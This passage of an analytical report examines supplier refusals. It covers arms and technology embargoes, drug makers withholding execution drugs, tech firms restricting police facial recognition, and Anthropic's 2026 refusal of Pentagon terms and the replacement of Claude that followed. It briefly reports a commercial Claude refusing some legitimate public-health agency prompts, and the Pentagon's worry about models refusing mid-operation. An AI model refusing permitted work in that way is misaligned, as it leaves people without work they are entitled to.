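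The threat of penalties can also stop a programme before it starts. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American sanctions since the late 1970s have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. States that depended heavily on the United States had the most to lose, so those that went ahead were mostly isolated governments that sanctions could hardly hurt. Counting only the programmes that sanctions halted would therefore miss most of their effect. Miller's study concerns economic and political punishment, not refusals to sell nuclear equipment, but a count of successful home-built centrifuges would likewise miss any states that were deterred from trying.

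### Guns, rockets and drone cameras

South Africa had years to prepare for a mandatory arms embargo. In 1963 the UN Security Council asked members to stop selling it weapons, but the ban became mandatory only in 1977. In between, the government bought licences to build a French armoured car and an Italian jet trainer, and in 1968 it founded a state arms company, Armscor.

South Africa's greatest success was the G5 howitzer. In Angola in 1975, Soviet-made weapons outranged South African artillery, so Armscor turned to Space Research Corporation, a company run by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull, which supplied long-range shells and the technology to make them. Bull went to prison in the United States for this in 1980, but South Africa already had the shells and the technology. The G5 entered service in about 1983 and could fire special shells nearly 40 kilometres, further than most guns of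 the time. South Africa sold it to Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War.

Aircraft were much harder to make. South Africa rebuilt its old French Mirage fighters with Israeli help, but by the late 1980s its pilots in Angola faced Soviet-made MiG-23s that outclassed their Mirages. In 1991 it abandoned a plan to build a new fighter. It began work on an attack helicopter, the Rooivalk, in 1984, but the air force received its first in 1999, five years after the embargo ended. The air force bought only 12, and no other country bought any. Also in 1999, the government ordered fighters from Sweden and jet trainers from Britain, which suggests that it had built its own aircraft out of necessity and not because they were better value.

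Because of the missile controls, Russia agreed in 1993 not to transfer the rest of its cryogenic rocket engine technology to India. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen and can lift heavier satellites. India eventually received seven complete engines. In 1994 it began a project to make its own, with an initial budget of a little over $100 million. The first Indian engine to fly failed in April 2010, and the rocket and its satellite were lost. The second flight, in January 2014, succeeded.

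India therefore took twenty years to build its own engine, far longer than it had taken to build its PARAM supercomputer. In the meantime it used the Russian engines and paid a European company to launch its heavier satellites. The Indian engine was about as powerful as the Russian one.

But the refusal did little to hold back India's missiles, which were Washington's concern. Cryogenic engines of this kind burn liquid hydrogen, which has to stay below about −253°C, so crews cannot leave it in a missile that must be ready to fire. India had already tested its Agni ballistic missile in 1989, and later versions with much longer ranges did not need cryogenic engines.

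Turkey moved faster. Its Bayraktar TB2 drone relied on a Canadian camera, the MX-15D, to find targets and guide bombs to them. Canada suspended exports in October 2019 after Turkish forces entered northern Syria. It later allowed some sales, then suspended them again in October 2020, when Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The next month, the Turkish company Aselsan tested its own camera on a TB2 that fired a guided bomb.

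Such a camera takes more than a month to design, but Aselsan had been making airborne cameras for years and already had this one in development. It was heavier than the Canadian model but good enough for the drone to stay in production and win export orders. Canada lifted its restrictions in 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

| Product | Time | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
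| South Africa's G5 howitzer | About eight years from the setback in Angola | Part of an arms industry that employed over 100,000 people at its peak | Among the best of its day |
| South Africa's Rooivalk helicopter | 15 years | Development spread over only 12 aircraft | Usable, but no foreign buyers |
| India's cryogenic engine | 20 years | Just over $100 million at the outset, plus foreign launches | Similar to the Russian engine |
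| Turkey's drone camera | A month to the first armed test, after years of earlier work | Not public | Heavier, but adequate |

The countries started from different points, so their times are not strictly comparable. But even within South Africa, a helicopter took nearly twice as long as a gun.

### Iran's American aircraft

Iran had a different problem because it already owned the weapons it could no longer buy. The shah had acquired 79 American F-14s, then among the most advanced fighters in the world, and more than 200 older F-4s. The United States cut off supplies after militants seized its embassy in Tehran in November 1979, ten months before Iraq invaded Iran.

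Iran held a large stock of spare parts, but American contractors had not finished the computer system meant to record where each part was. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, and agents bought parts on the black market. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration itself secretly sold Iran weapons, mostly anti-tank missiles and parts for air defences. Estimates of how many F-14s could fly at the worst point of the war range from about a dozen to several dozen.

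Over the following decades Iranian workshops learned to overhaul the aircraft and make many of the parts, and a few F-14s were still flying more than 40 years after the cut-off. But Iran never built a comparable fighter. The Kowsar, which it presented as home-made in 2018, closely resembles the American F-5, a design from the 1950s.

Making spare parts is in some ways harder than making a new product. Turkish engineers could design a camera around components they knew how to get, and accept some extra weight. Iranian engineers had to match thousands of parts that someone else had designed. Each part was needed in small numbers, and a poor copy could bring down the aircraft.

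The restriction on aircraft lasted, but Iran put much of its money into ballistic missiles and drones, which could do part of an air force's job by hitting distant targets. North Korea also concentrated on missiles, and the researcher Daniel Salisbury notes that it made huge advances despite an embargo on missile technology.

### Does denial speed up home production?

Politicians in embargoed countries often claim that the embargo made their country stronger, and some analysts agree. Goswami argues that restricting many technologies at once gives a target strong reasons to develop substitutes, and that these can eventually outperform the originals. This is plausible, because a local company that could never have competed with imports now has a guaranteed customer, and the government has a reason to fund it.

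The claim that a restriction brings home production sooner and the claim that it leaves the target better off need separate evidence. Suppose a country would start making its own engines in 20 years if it could keep buying them abroad. Sellers refuse to supply it, and it starts making them in 12. Home production has come eight years earlier, but the country has gone without the engines for 12 years. After that, the sellers lose its business and their influence over it.

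Turkey's case is the best evidence for the claim about speed, because the drone's maker had been buying the Canadian camera while the Turkish company Aselsan was developing its own. Canada's decision probably brought forward the switch to Aselsan's camera, but it did not create Aselsan's ability to make one.

India's engine is weaker evidence that denial speeds up domestic development. The original contract would have given Indian engineers the Russian technology, and it is hard to see how losing part of it helped them master the engine sooner. The refusal may still have kept India from relying on Russian engines indefinitely.

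The study of Russian firms mentioned earlier is closer to a proper test, because it compared firms that had relied on sanctioned imports with other firms. The restrictions set production back through 2023, though two years is a short time to build an industry.

Denial might also harden a government's resolve. *The Right Tool* (2021) compared policies for stopping nuclear weapons programmes and found that some of the most prominent coercive policies carried the greatest risk of making matters worse. Other forms of coercion did not carry the same risk, so the study does not support a general rule that pressure backfires. Offers of lasting cooperation had the best prospects.

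Montgomery points out that exports may discourage a buyer from inventing its own version of a product, and may give the seller chances to monitor or sabotage what it supplies. A seller that wants to keep a country dependent may therefore do better to sell it a limited version than to refuse. The risk is that the limited version is good enough for the purpose the seller feared.

None of these cases shows what the same country would have done over the same years without the restriction. South Africa was fighting in Angola and would have wanted better guns in any case. India had been building rockets since the 1960s. People who argue that denial backfires also tend to cite countries that succeeded in making what they were denied. Libya had oil money and spent many years under embargo, but it never developed an arms industry like South Africa's.

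### What the successful producers had in common

The countries that replaced what they had lost were not typical targets. They had most of the following:

- **An industrial base.** South Africa was already building vehicles and aircraft under licence, and Aselsan was already making cameras. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained workers and know-how for his centrifuges.
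- **Money over a long period.** India paid for its engine project for two decades, through a failed launch. Libya could afford a complete enrichment plant, so money was not enough by itself.
- **Political priority.** South Africa was at war and India saw its space programme as a matter of national standing. Montgomery thinks Libya may have wanted its nuclear programme partly as a bargaining chip.
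- **Some foreign components or knowledge.** The G5 used Bull's technology, the Rooivalk had French-designed engines, and India had Russian engines and documents to learn from.

The last of these gives suppliers some influence even over a capable target. Whoever sells a helicopter's engine can still stop a country that makes the rest of the helicopter. The same issue arises with the foreign equipment that Chinese companies use to make AI chips. But the supplier has to know which part the target cannot make. When fighting broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, the Austrian maker of the TB2's engine also suspended deliveries, but Turkey kept producing the drone.

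## Have companies that refused a government together held out?

The Austrian company that stopped supplying engines for Turkey's drones in 2020 made that decision itself, without a government ban. A government can prosecute exporters that ignore its restrictions, but a company that refuses a customer usually has only its contracts and reputation to back the refusal. In two American cases, several companies refused the same public buyers. Drug makers would not sell execution drugs to state prisons, and technology companies would not sell facial recognition to the police.

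### How execution drugs ran short

For decades, US states executed prisoners with three drugs. Sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, pancuronium bromide paralysed the muscles and potassium chloride stopped the heart.

The supply first failed because of manufacturing problems, which began in 2009 at Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, according to The Marshall Project's *How the Drug Shortage Has Slowed the Death Penalty Treadmill* (2016). The Death Penalty Information Center's *National Shortage of Drug for Lethal Injections Leads to Stays of Execution* reports that Kentucky's governor held off on some executions in August 2010 for lack of the drug.

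Hospira planned to restart production of thiopental in Italy, but the Italian authorities would not allow exports that might end up in executions. After talking to its wholesalers, the company concluded that it could not keep the drug from prisons, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Hospira kills production of death-row drug, Pentothal* (2011). It abandoned the drug in January 2011, so hospitals lost their American supplier too. Of the 35 states that used lethal injection, 34 had relied on thiopental, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011).

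Britain restricted thiopental exports to the United States in November 2010, and the European Union imposed controls on eight execution drugs in December 2011. *Death Penalty Drugs* (Gibson and Lain 2015) argues that European opposition to the death penalty reached American prisons through the drug market. *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate* (Berger 2020) argues that this account gives governments too much credit. Abbott Laboratories had objected to the use of its products in executions as early as 2001, and investors later added to the pressure. One financial firm withdrew $70 million from the drug maker Mylan because Mylan could not guarantee that its products would not be used in executions.

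Berger found that the companies, investors and doctors involved rarely coordinated. The London campaign group Reprieve came closest to organising them, by advising companies and publishing their statements. In May 2016, Pfizer became the 25th company to restrict sales, by Reprieve's count, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*.

Refusing cost these companies very little. The United States carried out only 46 executions in 2010, so the profit m in the supplier's calculation was tiny, while the damage to a drug maker's reputation, part of the penalty s, could be large. A seller in that position refuses regardless of what it expects other sellers to do. Reprieve's *Helping pharmaceutical companies stop their medicines being used to kill* also warned the remaining makers that they risked becoming the prisons' "go-to" suppliers and facing lawsuits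 and bad publicity. Grain exporters that kept selling to the Soviet Union in 1980 could charge more after others stopped, whereas the remaining drug makers faced greater risk as others left the market.

### Selling to hospitals but not to prisons

After thiopental became unavailable, many states turned to pentobarbital for executions. Its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, objected by letter, but Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that". Manufacturers mostly sell to wholesalers, which sell to pharmacies, hospitals and prisons.

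Later in 2011, to control who received its pentobarbital, Lundbeck stopped supplying the drug through general wholesalers, shipped it directly to hospitals and treatment centres, and made buyers promise in writing not to resell it. Other makers restricted distribution of their drugs over the next few years. Pfizer's policy covered seven drugs, and a distributor that broke it could face a claim for breach of contract and lose its supply, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*.

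The Intercept's *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) pointed out that Pfizer itself had never been known to supply prisons with execution drugs. Hospira, which Pfizer bought in 2015, had supplied them. Newspapers still reported that Pfizer had closed the last open-market source of the drugs.

Contracts work only if buyers tell the truth. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reiterate Opposition to Participating in Executions as States Scramble* reports that Arkansas obtained a Pfizer drug despite the company's restrictions. Berger writes that the state deceived a supplier into thinking it wanted drugs for medical use. In April 2017, with its stock about to expire, Arkansas executed four men in about a week. Companies have occasionally won in court. In July 2018 the drug maker Alvogen persuaded a Nevada judge to block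 the use of its sedative midazolam hours before an execution.

### What the prisons did next

Some states tried to import thiopental, and several bought or tried to buy it from a dealer who worked out of a London driving school. In 2011 federal drug agents confiscated supplies from at least six states that had no import permit. Nebraska sent $54,400 to a salesman near Kolkata and received nothing. Congress had written the import rules to keep medicines safe, not to restrict executions, but they blocked imports that the drug makers could not have blocked themselves.

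Other states tried new combinations of drugs. In 2014, executions using these combinations went badly wrong in Arizona, Ohio and Oklahoma, and each state later halted executions for years. In *The Surprising Cause of Increasingly Horrific Executions*, Boynton (2025) argues that the success of death penalty opponents partly explains the turn to crueller methods.

The most durable substitute came from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. Many of them also refused, including about 30 that Alabama approached. But a state does not need many sellers. Texas uses five grams of pentobarbital per execution, so one willing pharmacist could supply the 45 grams it needed for its nine executions in 2026, not counting any reserve.

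States hid the seller's name, which made it easier for such a pharmacist to sell to them. Georgia's 2013 law classes the supplier's identity as a "confidential state secret", according to The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015). Such a law reduces s in the supplier's calculation, because campaigners and investors cannot punish a seller without knowing who it is.

South Carolina's experience suggests that supplier anonymity matters. The state carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024, and its drugs expired in 2013. In 2023 its legislature passed a secrecy law, and within months the prison service had pentobarbital. Buying from anonymous suppliers may be expensive, since Arizona spent $1.5 million on pentobarbital in 2020.

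A few states changed their method of execution. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, as JURIST's *1,600th modern US execution carried out as death row population continues decline* (2024) notes. Louisiana adopted nitrogen and in March 2025 carried out its first execution in 15 years. Nitrogen makes up 78 percent of the air, so it is much harder to withhold than an anaesthetic.

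So far, though, new drugs have mattered more than new methods. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) records 39 executions by 19 November, all by lethal injection. Twenty began with the anaesthetic etomidate, 12 used pentobarbital alone, seven began with midazolam, and none used thiopental.

Prisons also need people who can give an injection properly, and most doctors refuse to take part. In May 2026 Tennessee officials called off an execution because they could not find a suitable vein. In September a prisoner there survived two doses, and the governor halted executions while outside investigators worked out why.

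### Did the refusals reduce executions?

The yearly totals come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026) and, for 2026, from its *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026).

| Year | Executions | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 98 | Modern peak |
| 2008 | 37 | Courts delay executions until the Supreme Court upholds the three-drug method |
| 2010 | 46 | Thiopental shortage begins to cause delays |
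| 2016 | 20 | Pfizer restricts sales; a court ruling halts executions in Florida |
| 2021 | 11 | Lowest total since 1988, during the pandemic |
| 2024 | 25 | Three states resume after more than a decade |
| 2025 | 47 | Florida carries out 19 |
| 2026, to 3 December | 40 | Florida carries out 21 |

The number of executions had already halved before the refusals began. If it had kept falling at the same yearly rate, there would have been about 30 in 2016 instead of 20. The comparison is rough because starting from the peak makes the earlier decline look steep.

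Texas offers a better test, because it kept finding execution drugs. It executed 248 people in the 2000s and, by Berger's count, 120 in the 2010s, a fall of 52 percent. In the rest of the country, executions fell 40 percent, from 342 to 204. If drug shortages had been the main cause of the national decline, executions should have fallen less in Texas than elsewhere.

Fewer death sentences explain part of the decline in executions. Courts imposed more than 200 a year from 1981 to 2000, but only 85 in 2011 and 23 in 2025. The effect takes a long time to appear, since at least half of the prisoners executed in 2026 had been under a death sentence for 25 years or more. About 2,000 people were still on death row in October 2025, so the country as a whole was not running out of prisoners to execute.

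Courts have both lowered and raised the number of executions. A Supreme Court ruling on Florida's sentencing rules stopped executions there in 2016. But the Court also rejected challenges to lethal injection in 2008, 2015 and 2019, and in 2025 it denied every request to postpone an execution.

The Marshall Project's April 2016 review helps separate these causes. Only four states were carrying out lethal injections at the time. Louisiana and Ohio had stopped because they could not find drugs, while Arizona, Arkansas and Oklahoma were in court over their drug sources. Verdict's *The Dreadful Failure of Lethal Injection* (2021) attributes the decline more to the breakdown of lethal injection than to advocacy, but advocates had encouraged the refusals that helped cause that breakdown.

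The recent rise in executions has little to do with drugs. Florida, which was already using etomidate, went from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the national increase of 22. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) attributes the change to Governor Ron DeSantis, who decides when executions take place. Outside Florida there were 24 executions in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to 3 December.

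The refusals probably had their largest effect in states like South Carolina, which wanted to execute prisoners and for years could not. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018, and Governor Mike DeWine postponed all eight executions scheduled there for 2026. He has long said that he grants such reprieves because drug companies are unwilling to supply the state. Berger warns against fully accepting such explanations. Where support for the death penalty is lukewarm, a shortage also gives officials a reason not to push very hard for executions.

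### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three technology companies restricted facial recognition within four days. On Monday IBM stopped offering its general-purpose software, and on Wednesday Amazon banned police from using its product for a year (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). On Thursday Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020).

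IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up very little by refusing to sell facial recognition to police. IBM's facial recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. Microsoft was not selling the technology to US police departments at the time. Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon.

Most police forces that used facial recognition bought it from less famous companies. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* cites Wall Street Journal figures from the time that put Clearview AI's police customers in the United States and Canada at 2,400. The Japanese company NEC supplied 20 law enforcement agencies. Clearview compares a suspect's face with billions of photographs copied from the internet. Its business depended on sales to police, which were negligible for Amazon.

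All three companies could therefore keep their promises without depriving the police of much. Amazon did more than it had promised, extending its ban indefinitely in 2021. But what a buyer loses when sellers refuse depends on the best seller that remains, and for most police forces that was the company they already used.

Nobody publishes a national count of police facial recognition searches, so the exact change in use is unknown, but the available evidence does not suggest a fall. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Clearview has a reason to advertise its popularity, and the figure covers only one product, but a sharp drop in overall use at the same time would be surprising. Cities such as San Francisco and Boston restricted police use by law, regardless of vendor.

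### What companies can do that states cannot, and the reverse

Companies can act much faster than a group of governments. The three technology companies needed four days, while the United States took more than eight years to put Wassenaar's spyware control into effect. Each company could refuse without waiting for the others to agree.

| | Company refusals | State restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Control over resale | Contracts with wholesalers and buyers | Export licences and criminal law |
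| Penalty for a rival that sells | Bad publicity, if anyone learns its name | Fines, prison or lost trade |
| Legal power of the buyer | May be able to change the seller's law | Usually none over the seller |

Drug makers also had better control over resale than many exporters of dual-use goods. Hospitals had no reason to risk their supply of anaesthetics by reselling to a prison, and a maker could trace a vial through a short chain of distributors. Resale is harder to control for a chip maker whose products pass through several traders in different countries.

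But a company cannot fine a competitor for selling, and an agreement between them not to sell is legally risky because American competition law may treat a joint refusal by rivals as an illegal boycott. Governments do not face this legal risk when they agree on export controls.

The greatest weakness of company refusals may be that the buyer can sometimes change the law. US states could pass secrecy laws to protect the pharmacists who supplied execution drugs, a power the Soviet Union did not have over the Japanese export law that applied to Toshiba Machine. The federal government went further in 2019, when the Justice Department concluded that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over drugs intended for executions. Between July 2020 and January 2021, the federal government executed 13 prisoners, its first executions in 17 years. A company that refuses its own national government,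 as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, faces a customer with even more legal power than a US state.

Company refusals and state restrictions can reinforce each other. Thiopental disappeared from American executions because its only domestic maker stopped producing it, European governments blocked exports and federal agents seized illegal imports. The drug makers could not have achieved this through contracts alone. Prisons could still carry out executions, however, because several other drugs would also kill a prisoner.

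## What happened when an AI vendor refused the Pentagon in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It remained willing to sell Claude for almost everything else the military wanted. The Trump administration stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make military contractors do the same. Within hours OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

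Only one company held out, so the refusal was not coordinated. But the dispute is good evidence of how fast a government can replace a leading AI model and what a company risks by refusing its own government.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always ruled out the two disputed uses, but the Pentagon still signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years.

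That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

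The Pentagon objected in principle, saying in a statement that it would not allow a vendor to "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's side on more practical grounds, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a tool that operations depend on.

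Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

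Anthropic refused on Thursday. On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be labeled a supply chain risk, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, and gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The United States had never before applied the label to an American company.

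### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI said that same Friday that it shared Anthropic's limits, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reported. Late that evening it announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, set out what the company had disclosed about the terms, which differed from Anthropic's in several ways:

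| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military uses | "Any lawful purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance | The contract prohibits both | The agreement reflects both limits |
| Further limit | None in dispute | No "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit scores |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | Safety systems under OpenAI's control, cloud delivery, security-cleared staff and the contract |

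Kahn found it unclear how an agreement could allow use for any lawful purpose and also contain the limits. He suggested that it might only refer to existing law on surveillance and to a military policy requiring human judgment over lethal force. If so, the limits could weaken when the law or policy changed, whereas Anthropic's limits would have lasted as long as its contract.

But OpenAI's terms may have been easier to enforce. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits on the military and could not directly see how the military used Claude. OpenAI could at least build some refusals into its models, and its staff would be involved in how the military used them.

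Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that after a backlash from the public and its own employees, OpenAI hastily changed its deal to add the surveillance guardrails that Anthropic had wanted. This suggests that public pressure could get a supplier to tighten its terms, though only after it had agreed to sell.

How freely the models may refuse requests is also in dispute. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contains this language, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording in an earlier draft. But Biddle had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the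 document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

### Moving off Claude

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks. At the time of the dispute, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be in use on those networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, later described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable it was (Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

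The Pentagon therefore had a new supplier within hours but needed months to put its models to work.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth sets a six-month handover; OpenAI announces its deal |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 17 March | An official says the move will take more than a month to begin |
| 31 August | OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil |
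| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| End of September | Michael's target for moving the rest |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made the March statement. The government had just labelled Anthropic's product a security risk. The military was still using the company's products in its wartime operations in Iran at that point, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

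A source close to Palantir, the defence company that hosted Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But the new model needs security approval, engineers have to rebuild whatever they connected to the old one, and users have to learn which mistakes the new one makes. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven, which supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets, used many prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

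Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, thought that recertifying replacements for use on classified networks could take 12 to 18 months (Parameter). But Michael predicted minimal disruption, telling a conference that the Pentagon was already adopting alternatives (MeriTalk).

The outcome was closer to Michael's forecast. He said that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon missed its own 180-day deadline of 2 September, when some work was still on Claude, but by his schedule the whole move would take about seven months. The 90% figure was his rough estimate, and he did not explain how he measured it.

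Most of the replacements came from companies the Pentagon already knew. In 2025 it had signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Anthropic. GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, had offered Gemini since December 2025, and the Pentagon had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The dispute removed Claude from that plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

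### Did the military lose performance?

Losing Claude disrupted some of the Pentagon's work at first. In March, officials told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, though one senior official said they should not have depended on a single tool.

By September, Michael was saying that the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had a strong motive to call the change a success. But his claim is plausible, because rival companies release new models every few months and the best model in February may not be the best in September.

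Another official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, which did not let users build AI agents or connect the models to their email. Claude might have been just as slow under the same restrictions. Nobody has published a comparison of the old and new models on the same military tasks, so the size of any lasting loss is unknown.

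Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and said that the Pentagon now wanted several. This makes another refusal less effective, because once several models have clearance and staff know how to use them, the Pentagon can replace any one supplier much faster than it replaced Anthropic.

### Rulings in San Francisco and Washington

Hegseth had based the supply chain label on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one version of the label in the spring. The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other in April. By then the government had backed away from Hegseth's order to contractors. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, contractors could trade with Anthropic as long as they kept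 Claude out of certain Pentagon work.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Lin noted that Pentagon officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after applying the label and had written "we are very close here". She struck down the label under one law, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

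On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the label reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

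The two courts saw the danger differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system and so could not switch it off. But a model's training can cause it to refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version. The episode makes the majority's concern understandable but is weak evidence that Claude would have failed in combat.

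While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

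Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Why rivals did not join

Anthropic had many sympathisers at other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported its position before making his own deal. Many of his employees signed an open letter backing Amodei's refusal, and Anthropic (2026) lists OpenAI employees among those who supported its request to suspend the label. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, told the appeals court that Hegseth had skipped required consultation and caused widespread confusion.

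Most of this support was for Anthropic's right to refuse without punishment. The open letter also endorsed the limits themselves, but employees could not commit their company to them. No other leading vendor turned down the Pentagon's terms.

Altman proposed a common position of a sort when he asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and said they should all be willing to accept. But those terms included "any lawful purpose", the language Anthropic had rejected, and they gave the other companies a reason to sign rather than hold out.

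In 2018, after employee protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the present Maven system. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

The Pentagon contract was too small to explain why rivals stayed out. Anthropic's was worth at most about $100 million a year, about half of one percent of the $18 billion or more in annual revenue the company was reportedly heading for. By this measure, Anthropic could afford to refuse as easily as the drug makers that would not supply prisons.

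The supply chain label was a much larger threat. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and some contractors dropped Claude at once. In the supplier's calculation set out earlier, a penalty for selling encourages a company to refuse. Here the government penalized refusal instead, which gave even a company that cared about the limits a strong reason to sell.

### The case that a joint refusal could have held

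Suppose that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all joined Anthropic in insisting on the same two limits in February. These were the four companies the Pentagon was pressing for unrestricted terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). They are far fewer than the dozens of governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a new company would need a great deal of money, computing power and expertise to catch up.

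The Pentagon would also have had no comparable model to switch to. Replacing Claude took about seven months even with three willing rivals, two of which had models that Maven users reportedly liked. Without those rivals, the Pentagon would have had to choose a weaker model, get it through security review and rebuild its workflows around it, all during operations in Iran.

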